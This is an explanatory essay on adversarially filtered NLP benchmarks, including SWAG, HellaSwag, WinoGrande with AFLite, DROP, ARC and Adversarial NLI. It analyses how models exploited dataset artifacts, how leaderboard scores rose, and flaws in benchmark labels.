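The best evidence for the first explanation comes from a model that nobody had trained on SWAG. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020) describes an experiment with RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining on more text. The researchers hid the words of an ending one at a time and recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each hidden word. An ending's score was the average of the logarithms:

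S = (1/L) × Σₖ log P(word k | all the other words)

L is the number of words in the ending. RoBERTa's answer was the ending with the highest score, meaning the one whose words it could best predict. This picked the right ending 72.5% of the time with the context and 60.6% of the time without it. Because RoBERTa wasn't fine-tuned, it couldn't have learned anything specific to SWAG's generator. The researchers attribute the result to pretraining on human writing, which they say leads a model to give higher probabilities to human sentences than to generated ones.

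They also ran the version without context on two tests of common sense whose wrong answers don't come from a language model. RoBERTa scored 54.6% on COPA, where chance is 50%, and 22.0% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%. If RoBERTa had been rejecting SWAG's endings purely because it knew more about the world, that knowledge might be expected to help on these tests too. The comparison is imperfect because CommonsenseQA's answers are often single words such as "waterfall", which are neither plausible nor implausible without a question. But COPA's answers are whole sentences, and the advantage almost disappeared there too.

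This result also suggests that BERT probably had much of its preference for real captions before fine-tuning, although fine-tuning made it better at finding SWAG's surface patterns. That would explain why 64 questions could be enough, since BERT would only have to learn to choose the ending that looked most like ordinary human writing.

There is also evidence for better understanding. The RoBERTa researchers tried a second scoring method, hiding the words of the context instead and measuring how well each ending helped the model recover them. The hidden words are then the same for all four endings, so differences in how the endings are written matter less. RoBERTa still chose correctly 48.3% of the time, nearly twice the rate of guessing. Part of this score probably reflects a real connection between the two sentences, although a garbled ending might also make the context harder to recover.

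BERT also made better use of the context than its 11.9-point gain suggests. Without the context, it got 25.2% of the questions wrong, and adding the context removed almost half of those errors. For ESIM with ELMo, adding the first caption removed only a quarter. The questions BERT couldn't answer from the endings alone are presumably the ones that depend most on the context.

The crowd workers' judgments of ESIM's mistakes give another rough check. They attributed about a third of the mistakes to malformed or implausible endings. If BERT had corrected only those, it would have gained about 13 points over ESIM, half of its actual gain. On the others, BERT may have reached the right answer through a cue that no worker noticed, and its 74.8% accuracy without context suggests that it often could.

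What BERT learned from SWAG carried over poorly to similar questions, which suggests that fine-tuning did not give it a general skill at predicting events. After training on SWAG alone, BERT-Large scored 42.1% on AQuA, where people scored 95.3%, and 34.6% on HellaSwag. Both tests were designed to fool BERT, which partly explains its low scores. But AQuA was not designed to fool GPT, which scored only 38.1% on it after the same training.

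On balance, this evidence supports a slightly weaker form of the diagnosis by Zellers et al. BERT did use the context, and used it better than the ELMo system had, but most of its lead over that system probably came from recognising machine-written endings. This skill helped on SWAG only because the generator's text was so poor.

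## HellaSwag: filtering again with BERT as the adversary

Zellers and colleagues released HellaSwag, a successor to SWAG, on 19 May 2019, seven months after BERT. The name is short for "Harder Endings, Longer contexts, and Low-shot Activities for Situations With Adversarial Generations". HellaSwag kept SWAG's format but replaced its LSTM generator with GPT and its small classifiers with BERT-Large. It also dropped the film captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

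In one of the new questions, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a WikiHow question about driving, one wrong ending advises the reader to stop at a red light for "no more than two seconds".

### Longer endings and repeated checks

Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT on the captions and articles, then sampled endings from it. They ran the same filtering loop as for SWAG but chose BERT's learning rate at random each round, which should make the endings less likely to be hard for only one training setup. In some rounds BERT learned nothing and scored about 25%, so they skipped the replacements.

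For WikiHow, they had to decide how long the endings should be, and tried one, two and three sentences. BERT started at between 70% and 90% in each case. Filtering brought it down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. (A figure caption in the paper describes the one-sentence result as random, which would be 25%.)

Each extra word gives GPT another chance to make a mistake that BERT can detect, so when endings are long, the filter runs out of convincing replacements. HellaSwag kept only five wrong endings per WikiHow context during filtering, compared with nine for the captions, because GPT generated fewer good ones at that length. SWAG's LSTM had hit the same limit at 75%.

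One-sentence endings would therefore have been the hardest for BERT, but people also need mistakes to spot generated text. Before any human checks, BERT scored 25.5% and people only 60% on the ActivityNet endings, which averaged 13 tokens, so many of these questions had no clear answer for people. On the two-sentence WikiHow endings, which averaged 41 tokens, BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, calling this a "Goldilocks zone" in which generated text is bad enough for people to reject but good enough to fool the best models.

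Most SWAG questions had been checked by only one worker. For HellaSwag, the team ran several rounds of checks, which mattered most for ActivityNet. Each question was shown with five wrong endings. The team kept the three that workers found least convincing and replaced the other two before the next worker saw the question. They also weighted each worker's votes by how often that worker's first choice was right, which they estimated from the worker's record. These checks raised the human score on ActivityNet to 94%. They also raised BERT's score, presumably because BERT had been choosing some of the endings that workers removed as too realistic.

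Finally, the team kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the right ending. The public version has about 60,000 questions, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Because of this selection, HellaSwag's human baseline is higher than it would have been on a random sample of the filter's output.

### Scores in May 2019

| System | SWAG | HellaSwag |
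|---|---|---|
| fastText | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT-Base | 81.6% (validation) | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| People (vote of five) | 88.0% | 95.6% |

BERT scored 1.7 points below the human baseline on SWAG and 48.3 points below it on HellaSwag. HellaSwag's human baseline came from 400 questions, 200 from each source, weighted by each source's share of the test. This sample gives a margin of error of about two points, compared with more than six for SWAG's baseline.

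BERT-Large scored higher than any other model even though it had been the adversary. The human checks had helped it, and it did better with ten passes through the finished training questions than with the three used during filtering. GPT scored 41.7%, although it had generated the test's wrong endings. Zellers and colleagues observed that making the questions adversarial for BERT seemed to have made them adversarial for every other model too. This held for the other models they had, but all of those were weaker than BERT-Large.

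BERT's wrong answers often matched the vocabulary of the context. One WikiHow passage suggests blaming unfinished homework on technology, such as a crashed computer or broken printer. The correct ending is that most people, including teachers, have had such problems. BERT-Large gave that ending a probability of 29%, and 62% to an incoherent one about a high-speed flight, a traffic report and a laptop that won't charge.

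The team also excluded some categories of activity and article from the training set and drew half of the test questions from them. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on new ones, so part of what it had learned was specific to particular subjects.

BERT-Large scored about 12 points lower on HellaSwag when it was trained on SWAG instead of HellaSwag, and it scored 28%, close to chance, on the WikiHow questions, a genre that SWAG lacks. Training on HellaSwag instead of SWAG lowered its SWAG score by 15 points, but it still reached 69% on SWAG's film captions, which it had never seen. Zellers and colleagues concluded that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. The 28% fits that conclusion, although some loss would be normal because how-to articles differ from captions in length, style and subject. The 69% is weak evidence that BERT learned anything more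 general from HellaSwag, since RoBERTa later scored 72.5% on SWAG without fine-tuning.

### Weaker adversaries and the forecast for stronger models

Zellers and colleagues wanted to estimate how difficult HellaSwag would be for models stronger than BERT-Large. Those models didn't exist yet, so they weakened the filter instead. They built versions of the WikiHow questions with five adversaries: SWAG's original style classifiers, an LSTM with ELMo vectors, GPT, BERT-Base and BERT-Large. They then fine-tuned and tested BERT-Large on each version, without having workers check the questions.

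Filtering with style classifiers barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large scored 63% on the questions filtered with BERT-Base, which has a third as many weights. The comparable score on questions filtered with BERT-Large was about 41%.

The team inferred that a stronger model at test time does better but that the advantage "is not enough to solve the task". That was true of the 63% score, since people scored 93.5% on unchecked WikiHow questions, but it was optimistic as a forecast for the benchmark. BERT-Large has the same design and pretraining text as BERT-Base, yet its larger size raised the score by 22 points, about two-fifths of the gap between BERT-Base and people. Nothing in the experiment suggested that a further increase in size would add fewer points.

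A second forecast used computing power. The team converted the reported pretraining time of existing models into hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the RTX 2080 Ti, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of those hours:

accuracy = a + b × log(GPU-hours)

On such a line, each further ten-point gain multiplies the computing needed by the same factor. Extended to the human baseline, the line reached a billion GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on one GPU. Zellers and colleagues called the estimate rough and assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware. They also doubted that more text would be enough, because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that stopping for only two seconds at a red light is a bad idea.

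The fitted line was probably too shallow, understating how much extra pretraining could raise accuracy. Its highest score came from BERT-Large, the only model whose mistakes had determined what went into the test. The experiment with BERT-Base suggests that being the adversary lowered BERT-Large's score by roughly 20 points. A new model with the same ability would not have lost those points.

Zellers and colleagues repeated the SWAG paper's suggestion for HellaSwag: once models solved it, researchers could build a new version with the best generator and adversary available at that time. They argued that benchmarks for tasks like this can't be static and should evolve with the models. They wrote that the task itself, as opposed to one dataset, could be called solved only when nobody can build a new version that models fail and people pass.

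The proposal usefully states in advance what would count as success. But the cycle could also stop because text generators improve. It needs a generator whose mistakes people notice but models miss, and better generators make fewer mistakes of any kind. In 2019, GPT's one-sentence captions were already good enough that people scored only 60%. The team got around this with longer texts and more human checks, and acknowledged that the future of such benchmarks was tied to progress in text generation. Each new version also starts a new scale, so comparing scores across versions can't show how much models have improved.

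### RoBERTa after 67 days, GPT-4 after almost four years

Zellers and colleagues kept the test answers hidden and ran a leaderboard. These are its main entries, with the scores on each source of questions:

| Date | System | Overall | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| 25 July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
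| 23 March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| 8 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

Facebook's RoBERTa closed 78% of the gap between BERT-Large and human performance on HellaSwag in 67 days. BERT had closed 94% of SWAG's gap in 56 days, so filtering with the strongest available model left somewhat more room for improvement but delayed the first big jump by only 11 days. Eight months after RoBERTa, Microsoft's ALUM raised the score by another 0.4 points.

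OpenAI tested the base version of GPT-4 with ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 95.3% on the hidden test and 95.6% on the validation questions, which OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-4 was level with people, given the two-point margin on the human baseline. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 85.5%, about the same as RoBERTa.

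The leaderboard shows less progress in the three years before GPT-4 than there was. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) reported 93.9% on HellaSwag in March 2021, but their model, UNICORN, never appeared on the leaderboard. They started from T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights, and trained it on six commonsense benchmarks together, including HellaSwag, and then on HellaSwag alone.

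The main text of their paper doesn't state whether the 93.9% comes from the hidden test or the validation questions. They used validation accuracy to choose the best version of the model, so a validation score would be slightly too high. The error is unlikely to be large, because other fine-tuned models reached similar levels. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, a collection of published scores, lists 93% for a version of DeBERTa, under a paper from June 2020. The official leaderboard lists neither result, and when Zellers closed it to new entries in November 2024, he remarked that most people had always used the validation set.

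If UNICORN's score counts, a model came within two points of the human baseline after 22 months. On the official leaderboard, this took 46.

UNICORN is also a better test of the billion-hour estimate than GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing GPT-4 took, and the total could have been very large, so GPT-4's score can't refute the estimate. UNICORN was built on T5, which came out in October 2019, five months after HellaSwag. Fitting a billion GPU-hours into those five months would have taken more than 250,000 processors running without a break, far beyond any training run of the time. UNICORN scored 1.7 points below humans.

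The condition about algorithms is only a partial defence, because RoBERTa gained its 38 points mostly from longer pretraining on more text. Other gains did come from better methods. OpenCodePapers lists 91.5% for ELECTRA-Large, which has 335 million weights, about as many as BERT-Large, and had also trained on another commonsense test. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that another model has swapped into a sentence, a skill close to telling GPT's endings from human ones.

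### Why the first 38 points came fast and the last ten slowly

Most of RoBERTa's 38-point gain over BERT-Large came from WikiHow, where it scored 46 points higher, compared with 23 points higher on ActivityNet. WikiHow supplied about two-thirds of the test, so it accounted for roughly 30 of the 38 points.

BERT did worst on WikiHow, where people found the wrong endings almost trivial to reject even before the checks. GPT made many mistakes in those long endings. The filter selected the ones that BERT-Large failed to detect, but a model with different pretraining would not necessarily miss the same ones.

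In April 2020, *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* tested RoBERTa on HellaSwag without fine-tuning, scoring each ending by how well the model could predict the ending's words when they were hidden. Without the context, RoBERTa chose the right ending 50.8% of the time. BERT-Large had scored 46.7% on the same validation questions with the context and after training on the whole training set. Giving RoBERTa the context raised its score by only eight points, to 58.8%. So a good part of what had made HellaSwag hard for BERT disappeared with a better-pretrained model, even when that model had only the endings and no training on the benchmark.

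ActivityNet supplied about a third of the test questions but accounted for two-thirds of the gap between models and people that remained after RoBERTa. Its endings are short, so they contain fewer mistakes that a model can detect. People had also scored only 60% on ActivityNet before the checks, and some of the doubtful questions probably survived. GPT-4 scored 1.5 points above people on WikiHow and 3.9 below them on ActivityNet.

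Part of the slowdown comes from measuring progress in accuracy points. RoBERTa gained 38 points over BERT-Large and GPT-4 gained only ten over RoBERTa, but the two gains cut the error rate by similar proportions. RoBERTa cut it by 72%, from 52.7% to 14.8%, and GPT-4 cut it by another 68%, to 4.7%. The second cut still took far longer.

RoBERTa, much like BERT, scored 4.2 points lower on the held-out categories than on those in its training set. But GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the held-out categories, 95.7% against 94.8%, as one would expect from a model that didn't rely on HellaSwag's training questions.

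### Faulty questions and the ceiling

By the time models matched people on HellaSwag, the quality of the questions had started to matter. For *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, review all 10,042 validation questions. They told Claude which ending was labeled correct. In the first round it marked nonsense and bad grammar, and in the second it judged whether the labeled ending was the best and whether others were equally good.

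| Claude's judgment | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ending is better than the official answer | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| At least one other ending is equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| All four endings are implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| The context is ungrammatical | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |

Claude judged only 4.9% of the questions to be free of problems. Many of the problems are harmless, since people can follow a clumsy caption. People wrote the ActivityNet captions used as contexts, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues can't be right to blame GPT for the ungrammatical contexts.

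The 21.1% is probably too high. If each of those questions had two equally good endings, and none were among the 3.7% with a wrong answer key, someone with perfect judgment would have to guess on the first group, would miss the second, and would score about 86%. But five workers voting scored 95.6%, so Claude probably counted many endings as equal when people still saw a difference between them. Its finding that ActivityNet has more doubtful questions than WikiHow is more reliable than its count of them. A smaller 2023 review by Edwin Chen, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, found errors in 36% of 300 questions.

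Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten newer models with the context removed. They scored each ending by the average log-probability of its tokens, and also let the two largest models see all four endings and name one. From their tables, one can work out roughly how often a model was right in each condition:

| Model | Endings only | Context and endings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, by probability | 47% | 62% |
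| Qwen 2.5 32B, by probability | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, by naming an ending | 70% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B, by naming an ending | 50% | 86% |

On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the context was removed. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" dummy text gave similar results. Wrong answers often stayed the same too, so the models can't simply have memorised the answer key. At least seven of the ten models got the same 39% of questions right from the endings alone.

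Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common sense and that nobody should use it in its current state. Models can clearly still pick a large share of the right answers from the endings alone, six years after HellaSwag was filtered to prevent this. But the 68% figure overstates the problem, because a model that answers correctly both with and without the context may still have used the context when it had it. When Qwen named an ending, the context cut its error rate from about 30% to 8%, so the context was essential for most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly from the endings alone.

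Their remedy is GoldenSwag, a subset of the validation questions. They removed questions in this order:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Unethical content | 6 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical context | 4,064 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical right ending | 191 |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 1,975 |
| Claude disagreed with the official answer | 89 |
| All endings implausible | 23 |
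| More than one good ending | 583 |
| Endings of very different lengths | 510 |
| At least seven of ten models right without the context | 1,076 |

This left 1,525 questions, 15% of the original, all but 27 of them from WikiHow. Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag and smaller ones scored lower, so the cleaner questions separate the two groups better. Without the context, the small models fell below chance, largely because Chizhov and colleagues had used the last step to remove the questions that the same ten models could answer without it. That step is another adversarial filter, and a model outside the group might still find clues in the remaining endings.

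Scores on the full benchmark are now so high that they are hard to interpret. LLM Reference, a site that tracks published results, lists 51 models with scores from 78.9% to 99.1%. The top score comes from an internal run by the internet company Cloudflare, which the site recorded in October 2026. If Claude was right that 3.7% of the answer keys are faulty, a model that always chose the best ending would score at most 96.3%. To reach 99.1% on the same questions, a model has to match at least three-quarters of the keys that Claude rejected. Either most of those keys are correct, or the model is using something other than plausibility, such as signs of human writing or answers it saw in training. The validation answers are public, so we can't tell which from the score alone.

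Chizhov and colleagues also looked at the questions where Claude rated every ending implausible. When Qwen named an ending on these questions, it still picked the official answer 83% of the time, and OLMo did so 75% of the time. The models may have picked the least bad option or recognised the one a person wrote. Either way, higher scores on these questions are poor evidence of better common sense.

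HellaSwag is still widely used. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, showed about 247,000 downloads of it in mid-2026. One reason is that small models' scores on it still vary widely. The eight models with one to two billion weights in Chizhov and colleagues' study scored between about 41% and 70%, but more than half of each model's correct answers were to questions it could also answer without the context.

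## Other benchmarks of 2018 to 2020, filtered and unfiltered

Scores on SWAG and HellaSwag each rose by more than 25 points within ten weeks of release. But the same group of researchers built both, in the same format and with machine-written wrong answers, so the pair can't show whether filtering generally has this effect. Four other well-known benchmarks of the period used a model to select or shape their questions: the ARC Challenge set, DROP, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 did not, and BERT raised scores sharply on both of those too.

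### ARC Challenge: exam questions that two simple programs missed

ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) came out in March 2018, five months before SWAG. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams for children aged about 8 to 13. They ran two programs on every question. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence matching the question and each answer, and picked the answer with the best match. The other used pointwise mutual information, the measure that had exposed giveaway words in SNLI, to pick the answer whose words occur unusually often near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs missed became the Challenge set, and the rest became the Easy set.

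The Easy set includes a question about what a barometer measures, because many web pages state that it measures air pressure. The Challenge set includes a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no web sentence states this in similar words, and "mineral" often occurs near "hardness", one of the wrong answers.

Nobody wrote these questions to fool a machine, so the filter only sorted them. It was still effective, partly because most of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried began by retrieving sentences similar to the question, much as the first filtering program did. The best system scored 27.1% on the Challenge set, where guessing scores 25.0%, and 59.0% on the Easy set.

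Clark and colleagues also gave the retrieval program a different collection of text to search, and its Challenge score rose from 1% to 20%, still below guessing. The near-zero score had therefore depended on using that program with the original documents. The facts it needed were mostly available. From a sample, the team estimated that their collection of 14 million science sentences mentions something relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that the collection often contained enough supporting text, even though simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences.

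Clark and colleagues published no human baseline. GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the Challenge set in March 2023, according to OpenAI's technical report, which can't have left much room for improvement. Researchers still use the set to compare smaller models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

### DROP: writing questions against a live model

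*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the adversary earlier, while people were still writing the questions, a method called model-in-the-loop collection. Crowd workers read Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games, and wrote questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. BiDAF, a 2017 reading-comprehension model, tried to answer each question as they worked, and they could submit only the questions it got wrong. BiDAF was already out of date, but the team had a version that was easy to run on a server.

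In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks how much more it sold for than the estimate. BiDAF answered with the sale price, "$16.3 million", instead of subtracting.

Answers to DROP questions are free text, so the main score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the official answer, and R is the share of words in the official answer that also appear in the model's. An answer with the wrong number scores zero on DROP.

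BERT scored 32.7 F1, only three points more than a system with ELMo vectors. The team's own model, which could also count, add and subtract, scored 47.0. The researchers answered 560 of the test questions and scored 96.4.

BERT would have failed most of DROP even if the adversary had been a model other than BiDAF, because it couldn't do arithmetic. In its usual form for reading comprehension, BERT can only copy a stretch of text from the passage, and for 45% of the training questions the answer isn't there to copy. On the development questions, it scored 70.1 when the answer was a single stretch of text and 14.8 when it was a number.

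DROP remained unsaturated for a long time by the standards of the period. In OpenAI's March 2023 report, GPT-4 scored 80.9 F1 with three worked examples in the prompt, and the best fine-tuned system listed there scored 88.4. Four years after DROP's release, both were well below the researchers' own score of 96.4.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

WinoGrande, from July 2019, is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about pronouns. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Models had already reached about 90% on a variant of the original set.

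For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write 77,000 new questions in pairs of this kind, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The team then needed to filter these questions, but considered SWAG's method unsuitable because a model can learn to recognise machine-written answers, as BERT apparently had, and because retraining an adversary as large as BERT in every round takes a lot of computation.

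Their alternative, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. It works as follows, with the settings for WinoGrande:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the data (6,000 questions) and discard that part.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 questions through RoBERTa once and store the vector it produces for each.
3. Train a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to predict the answers to 10,000 randomly chosen questions. Test it on all the others. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
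4. Give each question a predictability score.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 reach the threshold, or when fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

The predictability score is a simple fraction:

score(i) = correct predictions for question i / all predictions for question i

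A question's score is the fraction of correct predictions from classifiers that didn't train on it. If a question is left out of the training sample in 50 of the 64 runs and the classifiers get it right in 45 of those, its score is 45/50 = 0.90, so AFLite may delete it. If they get it right in only 30, its score is 0.60 and it stays. With two possible answers, guessing would give about 0.50.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explained what this procedure approximates. Ideally, one would find the subset S of the data, above some minimum size, on which the classifiers do worst. Their expected accuracy on questions they haven't seen is the average of the predictability scores:

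R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σᵢ score(i)

Here |S| is the number of questions in the subset. There are far too many possible subsets to check them all. Deleting the highest-scoring questions lowers the average immediately, but it also changes what the next classifiers learn, so AFLite has to recalculate all the scores in each round.

The patterns it found in WinoGrande were associations between words rather than single giveaway words. In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to in both by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey loves and the negative word with the thing he ignores.

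AFLite's weak point is that it deletes predictable questions regardless of why they are predictable. The vectors come from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, so a linear classifier may succeed because the vectors capture an artifact or because they capture the meaning of the sentence.

After filtering, 12,282 questions remained, 1,767 of them for testing. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test, BERT scored 64.9%, and a vote of three crowd workers scored 94.0%. RoBERTa had trained on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had deleted. It scored no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the combined training set. So training on the deleted questions helped RoBERTa on the filtered test. Either those questions contained more than artifacts, or the test still shares some of their artifacts.

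Sakaguchi and colleagues extrapolated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. Most of the later progress came from larger models instead. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) lists 91.2% for UNICORN, the 11-billion-weight model that also did well on HellaSwag, and says this came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few worked examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Neither model reached the human baseline. UNICORN fell 2.8 points short, which is more than sampling error would explain on a test of this size.

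### What AFLite did to SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on existing datasets, including SNLI, where models could guess many labels without reading the premise. They used RoBERTa's vectors and kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. To see how much of any drop in accuracy came from having less data, they also trained each model on 92,000 pairs chosen at random.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 pairs | Filtered SNLI |
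|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points, and the smaller training set accounts for only about four of them. Before filtering, RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people, and afterwards it scored 15.2 points below. AFLite had created considerable room for improvement without anyone writing a new question. Repeating the filtering contributed to the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the team deleted the same number of pairs in a single pass with a single model.

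The human score also fell by ten points, so some of the new difficulty probably comes from doubtful labels. Le Bras and colleagues give an example of a pair that AFLite kept, in which the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, though many readers would say that the premise entails the hypothesis. A model that chooses entailment is therefore marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

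An experiment with artificial data shows more clearly what AFLite removes. The team arranged two classes of points in concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and added features that gave away the class of 75% of the points. With the circles far apart, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could separate the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the circles close together, the flexible classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 70.7%. AFLite had removed most of the artificial clues, along with some points that were easy for legitimate reasons.

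Some evidence suggests that the same happened on SNLI. HANS tests whether models mistake overlapping words for entailment. On one of its three kinds of question, RoBERTa scored 46.3% when trained on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and 28.2% when trained on the full dataset, which was three times as large. Filtering also made other datasets much harder. RoBERTa's score fell from over 90% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and to 77.7% on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and the best image classifier's score fell from 84.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet.

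### Adversarial NLI: three rounds against stronger models

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same task as SNLI but had people write examples to fool a live model, as DROP had. Each worker received a passage and a label, such as contradiction, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Workers had five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds, and saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. If the model made a mistake, at least two other people had to confirm the label before the example could go into the test.

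After each round, the team trained a stronger adversary on the questions collected so far. The first round used BERT-Large. The second and third used a group of RoBERTa models, and the program picked one at random for each attempt so that workers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single model. Workers got the model to make a confirmed mistake in 18% of attempts against BERT and 8% to 9% of attempts against the RoBERTa models.

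These are the test scores of models trained on all three rounds and older datasets. XLNet is another pretrained transformer from 2019. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Round | Adversary | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models with more training | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

XLNet had the highest score over all three rounds, 55.1%. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa barely used the passage. A version given only the hypotheses scored within three points of the version given both passages and hypotheses.

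Nie and colleagues reported no human accuracy for comparison. An expert reviewer judged 3% to 4% of the development questions ambiguous or debatable, so a careful reader would probably score above 90%. The team designed the benchmark to last longer than its predecessors, but wrote that researchers could always collect another round if models solved it quickly.

### GLUE and SQuAD 2.0: the unfiltered comparison

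We can only tell whether filtering affected how quickly SWAG saturated by comparing it with unfiltered benchmarks from the same months. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising paraphrases, and averaged the scores. It didn't use a model to select questions, though one of the nine datasets, WNLI, comes from Winograd problems that experts had written by hand to defeat simple statistical methods.

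Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice questions for each task, then took a vote of five workers on up to 500 test questions. The human score was 87.1. The best system score was 70.0 at GLUE's launch in April 2018 and 83.9 by 24 May 2019.

Six weeks later, XLNet had reached 88.4 on GLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, *SuperGLUE*, 2019). Models had therefore passed the GLUE score of briefly trained non-experts in less than 15 months. That standard was low, since workers averaged 93.7 on the questions where all five agreed, compared with BERT's 83.5. For GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, the researchers ran BERT on each proposed task and rejected those that were too easy for it, which filters whole tasks instead of single questions.

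An average over nine tasks also hides sudden jumps on individual ones. On WNLI, which nobody had filtered against a model, no leaderboard system had beaten 65.1% as of May 2019. That is the score for always giving the most common answer, while people scored 95.9%. Within a couple of months the best score rose to 90.4%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to people, because researchers had found a way to generate extra training data.

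SQuAD 2.0 is harder to classify. In the original SQuAD, a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph that always contains it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added about 54,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a system must also abstain when there is no answer. They describe these questions as written "adversarially", which could suggest a model in the loop.

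For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers saw a paragraph and its existing questions, and wrote similar-looking questions that the paragraph couldn't answer. Each new question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, a question might ask for the name of a 1937 treaty when the paragraph mentions such a treaty without naming it, but names a 1940 law. These two requirements target shortcuts that earlier research had found in models, such as matching words or looking for any answer of the right type. Because no model's mistakes decided which questions stayed, SQuAD 2.0 belongs with the unfiltered benchmarks, although people were trying to make it hard.

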